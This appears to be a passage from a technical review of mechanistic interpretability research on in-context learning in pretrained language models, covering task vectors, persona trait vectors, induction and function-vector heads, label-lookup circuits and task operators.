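In Han and colleagues' synthetic network, clusters formed and accuracy rose together in sudden steps. To see whether this also happens in a language model, they studied the open model OLMo-7B, whose developers published copies from many points in its training. Between steps 1,000 and 500,000, decodability and accuracy also rose together, but gradually.

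Han and colleagues attribute the smoother rise to the many tasks that a language model learns at once. Averaging the curves over several tasks may also contribute, because the average would rise smoothly even if each task improved suddenly at a different time.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) also supports this possibility. It tracked separate parts of in-context learning through the training of two OLMo-2 models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Both could copy a repeated label at the earliest checkpoint. The ability to retrieve the label that matches the query's category came last, appearing in the larger model by 630 billion training tokens and never in the smaller one. A single score for in-context learning would not separate these stages.

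The joint rise in OLMo-7B also doesn't show that encoding and use develop at the same time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found a delay between them in Pythia-6.9B on subject–verb agreement, which requires choosing between forms such as "is" and "are". Early in training, a probe could tell from the hidden states whether the subject was singular or plural, but the model's output did not yet reflect it. Subject number is a feature of a single sentence, not a task inferred from demonstrations, but a similar delay could have gone undetected between the OLMo checkpoints.

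### Natural and unnatural tasks in 12 models

Decodability compares finished states, so it reveals little about how a state reaches its cluster. Yan and colleagues tracked this process in 12 models from seven families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used 12 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, including translation, antonyms and country to capital. Each prompt had 20 demonstrations, and the task vector was the average state at the colon after the query, taken over 100 prompts.

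To measure how much of a new state $h$ the task vectors explain, they found $\hat h$, the closest point to $h$ in the subspace that the vectors span, and calculated

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average state over all prompts. A value of 1 means that the state lies in the subspace, and a value near 0 means that it lies almost entirely outside.

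Each natural task had an unnatural variant that the model probably never saw in training. For four tasks, the variant altered the input word, so "run" became "runrun" or "cat" became "caT". For the other eight, it spelled the normal answer backwards or replaced letters with similar-looking digits. The demonstrations are enough to work out these rules. Yan and colleagues also measured ordinary prose as a baseline. The table gives $R^2$ at the layer where each model's natural tasks scored highest. That layer was between 41% and 71% of the way through the network.

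| Prompts | Eleven models | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Natural tasks | 0.51 to 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Unnatural variants | −0.05 to 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary prose | −0.12 to 0.05 | 0.38 |

In 11 models, the states for natural tasks lay largely in the subspace and those for the variants lay almost entirely outside it. The exception is Gemma-3-4B, whose states share a large common direction regardless of input, so even ordinary prose scores 0.38. The variants score hardly more than prose, as in the other models, which suggests that the exception is at least partly a problem with the measure. But the paths of the variants also did not separate from the task plane in Gemma, and Yan and colleagues offer no explanation. Gemma is the only one of the 12 models that also processes images.

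The models can perform some of the unnatural tasks, so they must use information outside the subspace. Qwen2.5-7B doubled the word correctly for 73% of queries and capitalised the last letter for 53%. The small networks similarly handled unseen tasks with directions almost perpendicular to the task plane.

It is less certain that the variants fall outside the subspace because they are unnatural. The subspace is built from the 12 natural tasks, so an ordinary task not among them might fall outside it too. A useful control would be to build the subspace without one natural task and then measure that task's prompts.

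Yan and colleagues also wrote each state as a mixture of five task vectors and checked whether the right task had the largest weight. Accuracy was 0.18 to 0.32 after one demonstration (chance is 0.20), at least 0.97 in every model after four, and 1.00 after 20, when the right task's average weight was about 0.95.

The result after one demonstration is hard to explain as a posterior over these five tasks, because a single English–French pair would largely rule out antonyms, plurals and the past tense. But the model may consider many other tasks, or the state after one demonstration may differ from the 20-demonstration states for reasons unrelated to the task.

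Llama-3-8B was among the models with a perfect score after 20 demonstrations, but its median accuracy on the 12 tasks was only 0.08. Such low accuracy for a model of this size may be partly due to how the test counts the first token of each answer. At face value, though, the task could be identified perfectly from the states of a model that usually failed to perform it. Gemma-3-4B had the weakest separation and the highest median accuracy, 0.80. Across these models, then, clearer task separation did not go with better performance, unlike the trend that Han and colleagues found across tasks.

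### Personas as latent tasks

In a second test, the latent task is a personality trait. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a list of first-person statements by someone with a certain trait, followed by the line "Another statement about myself:". They used psychopathy, interest in science and agreeableness, which were the most clearly separated of the five traits they measured. The vector for each trait was the layer 6 state at the end of the final line, averaged over three lists of 128 statements. They then described the states for new lists as mixtures of the three vectors, with weights that add up to one. The table shows the results for lists of psychopathic statements.

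| Statements in the list | Psychopathy weight | Science weight | Agreeableness weight | Share of the state explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The method largely determines both ends of this path. Without any statements the three prompts are identical, so every weight is 1/3. The trait vectors come from lists of 128 statements, so a new list of that length should produce a state near its trait's vector if the states are reproducible. The steady rise in between is more informative because it means that a longer list moves the state further in the right direction, although the three vectors explain little of the state until the list is long.

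The weight also rises slowly for a posterior probability. A statement like "I don't really care what others think about me" is much more likely from a person with one of the three traits than from a person with another. An ideal observer would probably be nearly certain of the trait after 16 such statements, but the weight was still 0.60.

A test with mixed lists supports the same conclusion. When Yan and colleagues combined psychopathic and science-loving statements in lists of 32, the weight on psychopathy increased almost linearly with the share of psychopathic statements. If a single trait had produced the whole list, and each statement were only twice as likely under its own trait, a list with 24 statements of one kind and 8 of the other would favour the majority trait by about 65,000 to one. The linear result fits better with averaging, or with inference that allows one person to have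 both traits. But a plain average does not explain the slow rise, because its expected value is the same for one statement as for 128.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave nearly the same final weight, 0.955, after its first layer. That early in the network, the state may reflect little more than the typical vocabulary of the statements.

Yan and colleagues took the idea from a behavioural study. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked the same Llama model whether it would say certain statements, after showing it up to 128 answers in keeping with a trait. They treat the probability of an answer that fits the trait as the model's belief in the trait, and describe its log odds as

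$$b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a\,m.$$

Here $b$ is the starting belief, $N$ is the number of examples and $m$ is the strength of a steering vector added to the hidden state. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the examples count, and $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's average answers at steering strengths left out of the fit.

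Steering is an intervention, so it provides causal evidence that a direction in the hidden state can replace part of the evidence in the prompt. The evidence that the model computes a correct Bayesian posterior is weaker, because Bigelow and colleagues fit $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's behaviour. Exact Bayesian updating on independent and equally informative examples would also require $\alpha = 0$.

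Yan and colleagues repeated their measurement with these questions and five traits. The weight on the correct trait rose from 0.20 to about 0.7, and its correlation with the log odds of the model's answers was 0.92. The high correlation is unsurprising because both quantities increase with the number of examples. Yan and colleagues describe their evidence from pretrained models as observational and have not yet steered a pretrained model with the trait vectors.

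### The missing posterior

Unlike in the small networks, Yan and colleagues had no exact posterior to compare these weights with. The weights could shift towards the right task and still be far from the correct probabilities.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether models' predictions are consistent with Bayesian inference, without needing to know their priors. It uses a rule that every Bayesian predictor follows when the order of the data doesn't matter. For example, if a model has seen 50 coin tosses and then generates another 50 itself, its probability of heads on the next toss should stay the same on average, because its own output contains no new information about the coin. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke this rule in some of the experiments, mainly when they generated long sequences. Those models are now old,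 but the result shows that in-context learning can work well without being exactly Bayesian.

Another approach is to choose data whose correct posterior is known. Balcells and colleagues gave six pretrained models sequences of 20,000 letters from hidden Markov models, most of which they had designed. Linear probes recovered the posterior over the current hidden state with an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.99. The researchers then replaced the model's internal state at the last ten letters with one that encoded a different posterior, and the predictions moved to match it. Inserting a random posterior did not have this effect.

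This is stronger evidence than the persona test, since the correct answer is known and the intervention is causal. But the posterior describes the current state of a single process, whereas a task vector concerns which process is generating the sequence. Balcells and colleagues fitted their probes after 15,000 letters, when the model had probably already identified the process.

A third option is to train a model on text with a hidden variable whose statistics the researchers control. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) did this with a variable that takes eight values and sometimes switches between them. A linear readout recovered the ideal observer's posterior from the trained model's hidden states. The $R^2$ was only about 0.08 lower for a control model trained on text where the eight values appeared equally often but did not follow the switching rules. Most of the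 match therefore came from recognising the current value in the text, not from combining it with knowledge of how the variable changes.

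## Which components carry the task in pretrained models

The small trained networks suggest two ways a language model might use its demonstrations. One is a circuit that encodes each demonstration, averages the results into a task vector and decodes that vector together with the query. The other is the induction head, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token without summarizing the demonstrations. Researchers had already found induction heads in large models, but Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had found a large-model circuit that builds and uses a latent task representation. Several studies have found parts of such a circuit, mostly by removing or editing attention heads.

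### Which heads matter for few-shot accuracy

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed induction heads as the main source of in-context learning. Part of its evidence came from small attention-only models. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed just as the models got better at using context, and removing the heads made the models worse at it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, the ones that Todd and colleagues' method selects. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters:

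1. Give every head an induction score. The model reads 50 random tokens and then the same 50 again. The score is the share of attention that the head, at each repeated token, puts on the token that came next the first time.
2. Give every head a function-vector score by Todd and colleagues' procedure, using 26 tasks.
3. Remove between 1% and 20% of the heads, starting with the highest scores of one kind, by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts.
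4. Measure accuracy with ten demonstrations on 19 other tasks, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random heads.

Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads, and the gap widened in larger models. Removing induction heads still lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. However, function-vector heads and induction heads are hard to separate. The top 2% of heads for each type overlapped little or not at all, but in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score.

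Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment, but when they removed induction heads, they spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still did a lot of harm. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind had a similar effect.

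The older work disagrees mainly because it measured in-context learning differently. The 2022 study counted a model as learning in context if it predicted the 500th token of a text better than the 50th, which is a different ability from inferring a rule from ten examples. By the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew.

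The experiment's design favours function-vector heads in two ways. First, the function-vector score measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score only measures where a head attends in random text. It is therefore unsurprising that removing the heads with the highest function-vector scores hurts few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. Second, the exclusion rule protects only the top 2% of induction heads, so many of the removed function-vector heads were probably fairly strong induction heads too. The experiment shows that these tasks mostly do not need pure induction heads, but it is less clear that induction plays no part in what function-vector heads do.

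### Induction heads come first in training

Yin and Steinhardt also measured heads' induction and function-vector scores at eight points in the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

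Gibson and colleagues' networks show the same order when the number of training chains is intermediate. An induction head forms quickly, and the averaging circuit later replaces it. The second layer has only one head, so that head has to switch from matching to averaging, much as some Pythia heads seem to do.

Pythia 6.9B differs from the small network in other respects. The small network has only one head in its second layer, so when it starts to average, it loses its induction head and can no longer predict new chains. Pythia has 1,024 heads and keeps many induction heads to the end of training. The switch in the small network is a form of overfitting to the stored chains, whereas Pythia's accuracy on few-shot tasks keeps improving.

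The two circuits may also help each other in a language model instead of competing. Yin and Steinhardt prefer the view that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads. A remark by Bakalova and colleagues suggests how this could work. At the final separator of a few-shot prompt, a head that looks for what followed earlier separators will attend to the demonstrated outputs. An induction head already does this, so to become a function-vector head it would only have to change what it reads at those positions. This is speculative, and the Pythia evidence is only about timing. Gibson and colleagues slowed one circuit during training and saw the boundary between the two move. A similar experiment in a language model would be to suppress induction heads during training and check whether function-vector heads still form.

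### Do function-vector heads average?

If a language model contains the averaging circuit, function-vector heads are the obvious candidates for the averaging step. This fits what Wang and colleagues found, that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of per-example vectors. The sum explained at least 87.5% of the variance on average, and inserting it into a prompt without demonstrations recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector gave.

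Every attention head outputs a weighted average, so part of this result is guaranteed. The result is still informative because one weight per example position worked for all the selected heads together and for every prompt in a batch.

On ordinary prompts, the heads spread their attention fairly evenly, with a preference for recent examples. They favored unambiguous examples more when the examples could attend to one another. In one past-tense test, the three unambiguous examples out of ten received 61% of the attention with this access and 32% without it. Gibson and colleagues' circuit has no such preference built in, since it pools diffusely and relies on the embeddings to represent how informative a transition is.

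Bakalova and colleagues tested whether encoding each demonstration separately and then pooling the results is enough to perform a task. In Gemma-2 2B, they cut every connection between positions except those from each input to its own output, from the outputs to the final separator, and from the query to that separator. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the capitalisation and country-to-capital tasks. With ten demonstrations, restoring connections between demonstrations brought accuracy back to at least 90% of the full model's.

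These connections mostly carried information to later examples about what kinds of words the inputs and outputs were. They mattered more when the examples were ambiguous. On past-tense prompts where most verbs also fit copying, removing the connections reduced accuracy from 95% to 56%. Averaging independent embeddings is therefore only part of what Gemma does. Its examples also interact before pooling, which is closer to Raj and Reddy's theory, where each layer's embedding depends on the results of earlier layers. In Gemma, though, information passes only from earlier examples to later ones.

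Neither study found that the heads select examples by their similarity to the query, at least on most tasks. Bakalova and colleagues replaced the keys or queries in the pooling step with those from other prompts for the same task, and accuracy hardly changed. This rules out both the token matching of an induction head and the input matching of the linear-attention solution to regression, which weights each demonstration by its similarity to the query.

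### Looking labels up instead

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* describes a mechanism that does depend on the query. It studied Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on prompts that give sentences arbitrary labels, for example "foo" after pleasant experiences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. The model has to label a new sentence:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the token for its label. That token then holds both the class and the label.
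2. At the final arrow, other heads compute the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the classes stored at the label tokens and copy the matching label.
4. A signal that some label has occurred more than once switches the lookup on. Without it, the heads attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.

The evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one sentence. The margin is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. In Qwen, replacing a sentence with one of the other class changed the margin by 2.87 nats, and 2.35 nats of that change came through the keys at the label tokens, which the upper heads compare. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class changed the margin by 0.08 nats. Removing twenty of the lookup heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while removing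 twenty random heads had almost no effect.

In this account, no activation has to hold a summary such as "unpleasant means bar". The lookup heads' output depends on the query, so it is not a task vector. The heads are in effect induction heads that match by meaning instead of by token. An induction score based on random tokens could easily miss them, so Yin and Steinhardt's result does not rule out an important role for this kind of induction.

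The type of task probably explains much of the difference. A model can store the capitals of countries, but it must get from the prompt that "bar" means a bad meal. Similarly, the small Markov networks used an induction head for chains they had not stored. The comparison is loose because the lookup study covers only two classes, short sentences and at most twelve demonstrations.

Models may use yet another circuit to complete abstract patterns. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) studied patterns such as ABA made of arbitrary tokens. The circuit was already working when prompts had too few examples for high accuracy, which suggests that further examples strengthen it rather than create it.

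### Why the middle layers?

In pretrained models, task vectors usually work best in the middle of the network. Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in the early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper. In Gemma-2 2B, information moves between the examples in the lower half of the network and is pooled mostly in the middle and upper layers. In Yang and colleagues' small regression networks, by contrast, the vector appeared in the second layer of three-layer networks and in no single layer of deeper ones.

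Some of this mismatch comes from the number of layers. Gibson and colleagues' network has two layers and needs the first to join neighbouring states, so pooling can only happen in the second. Small networks with more layers look more like language models. The clusters in Han and colleagues' 12-layer network separated after layer 5, and the mixture of task vectors fitted Yan and colleagues' six-layer Markov network best in its middle layers.

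The layers that follow may be needed to retrieve stored knowledge. Once a language model has identified the task as "country to capital", it still has to recall the capital of the country in the query. The decoder was also the bottleneck in Gibson and colleagues' minimal model, and a language model covers far more tasks, so it may need many layers after the pooling step. However, Yang and colleagues' network for modular offsets formed its vector late even though it still had arithmetic to do. A better test would compare tasks within one pretrained model. If stored knowledge is the reason, a vector for copying a word should still work when inserted at layers too late for a vector for a task that requires recalling a fact.

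The extraction method may also produce part of the pattern. Hendel and colleagues' patch discards the information the last token has gathered about the real query, which is substantial in late layers. Accuracy would therefore fall in those layers even if the task information were still present and in use.

### Task operators

A task vector is an activation at one place in the network. A task operator, which Xiong and colleagues introduced, is a set of corrections to the outputs of all attention heads at several token positions. It relies on the identity $u = w\,u' + b$, where $u$ is a head's output with the demonstrations visible and $u'$ is its output with them hidden. The identity is exact because softmax weights sum to one and hiding the demonstrations doesn't change the proportions among the other tokens' weights. If the demonstrations take 60% of a head's attention, $w$ is 0.4 and $b$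 is what the head reads from the demonstrations.

Fitting the operator requires no gradient descent:

1. Run the model on eight demonstrations followed by a query, and repeat this for 32 queries without using their answers.
2. Record $w$ and $b$ for every head at every token from the query onwards, including the tokens of the model's answer.
3. Average them over the queries. Each fixed token of the prompt template, such as an arrow, gets its own average. The words of the query share one average, and so do the tokens of the answer.
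4. For a new query without demonstrations, multiply each head's output by its $w$ and add its $b$, and do the same for every token of the answer.

The correction depends on the new query, unlike an added vector, because $w$ rescales the head's output for that query. Averaging makes the replay approximate, but Xiong and colleagues found that $w$ and $b$ vary little between queries of the same task.

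The table gives accuracy in Qwen3-8B, in percent.

| Task | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0 | 69 | 49 | 37 | 67 |
| Uppercase | 0 | 100 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Reversal | 0 | 67 | 9 | 21 | 60 |
| Removing duplicates | 0 | 77 | 9 | 57 | 66 |
| School maths problems | 59 | 91 | 74 | 64 | 79 |

A single vector is nearly enough for uppercase but fails on reversal, where the model has to return to a different part of the input for each token of the answer. In an experiment on Qwen3-4B, an operator restricted to the template tokens scored 8% on reversal, compared with 39% for the full operator and 2% for a task vector. Most of the gain on reversal therefore came from also acting on the query and answer tokens. For translation, acting on the template tokens alone was enough.

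Xiong and colleagues also tried the scaling and the shift separately at the template tokens. Each scored zero on all the word and sequence tasks, and they conclude that both are necessary. That conclusion does not hold for additive vectors in general, because in the same model the ordinary task vector scored 92% on uppercase and the function vector 95%, both without any scaling. The shift-only version probably failed because it changed every head in every layer at once, without the scaling that normally makes room for the shift.

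The operator loses most of the compression that makes task vectors interesting. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional states, the shifts alone take about 131,000 numbers per token position. The operator is closer to a record of what every head read than a summary of the task. It should also fail on arbitrary labels if the model looks them up by class. The value of $b$ would then contain "foo" for some queries and "bar" for others, and the average would favour neither. Xiong and colleagues did not test such a task.

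*Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the query. It fits a linear map that predicts, from the model's final hidden state without demonstrations, how demonstrations change that state. Across eight classification benchmarks and five models, this raised average accuracy by 9.2% over earlier task-vector methods. Immediately before the decoder, a fixed vector adds the same amount to a label's score for every query, so it can correct a general preference for one label but cannot help the model tell queries apart. The result is only weak evidence about whether one vector is enough in the middle of the network, because a vector inserted there can still interact with the query in later layers.

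### The missing evidence on MLPs

In the small Markov networks, MLPs do both the encoding and decoding. The evidence from pretrained models is mostly about the attention between these steps. Yin and Steinhardt removed only attention heads, Wang and colleagues decomposed the output of such heads, and Bakalova and colleagues traced connections between positions without interpreting the MLPs.

The most direct evidence on MLPs comes from the lookup study, which also tested labels with meanings, such as "animal" and "food". Swapping the two labels separated the part of the margin that follows the demonstrations from the part that follows the meanings of the words, and the two parts were about equally large. Removing the MLPs, except for some late ones that belong to the circuit, reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels and 1.1 with arbitrary ones. This suggests that MLPs supply stored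 knowledge about the labels, but the experiment did not involve decoding a task vector.

No one has traced the whole path causally in one pretrained model, from the MLPs that encode the demonstrations, through the heads that pool them, to the MLPs that apply the result to the query. One could start by replacing the MLP outputs at the demonstrated answers with their best linear approximation. If the model uses the averaging circuit, the function vector should lose information about how inputs and outputs are paired but keep information about what kinds of words they are. One could then hold the vector fixed and remove later MLPs one at a time to see which of them turn it into an answer. The removals would have to damage few-shot answers more than the same model's answers to plainly worded questions. Otherwise, they might only show that the model needs those MLPs to recall facts.
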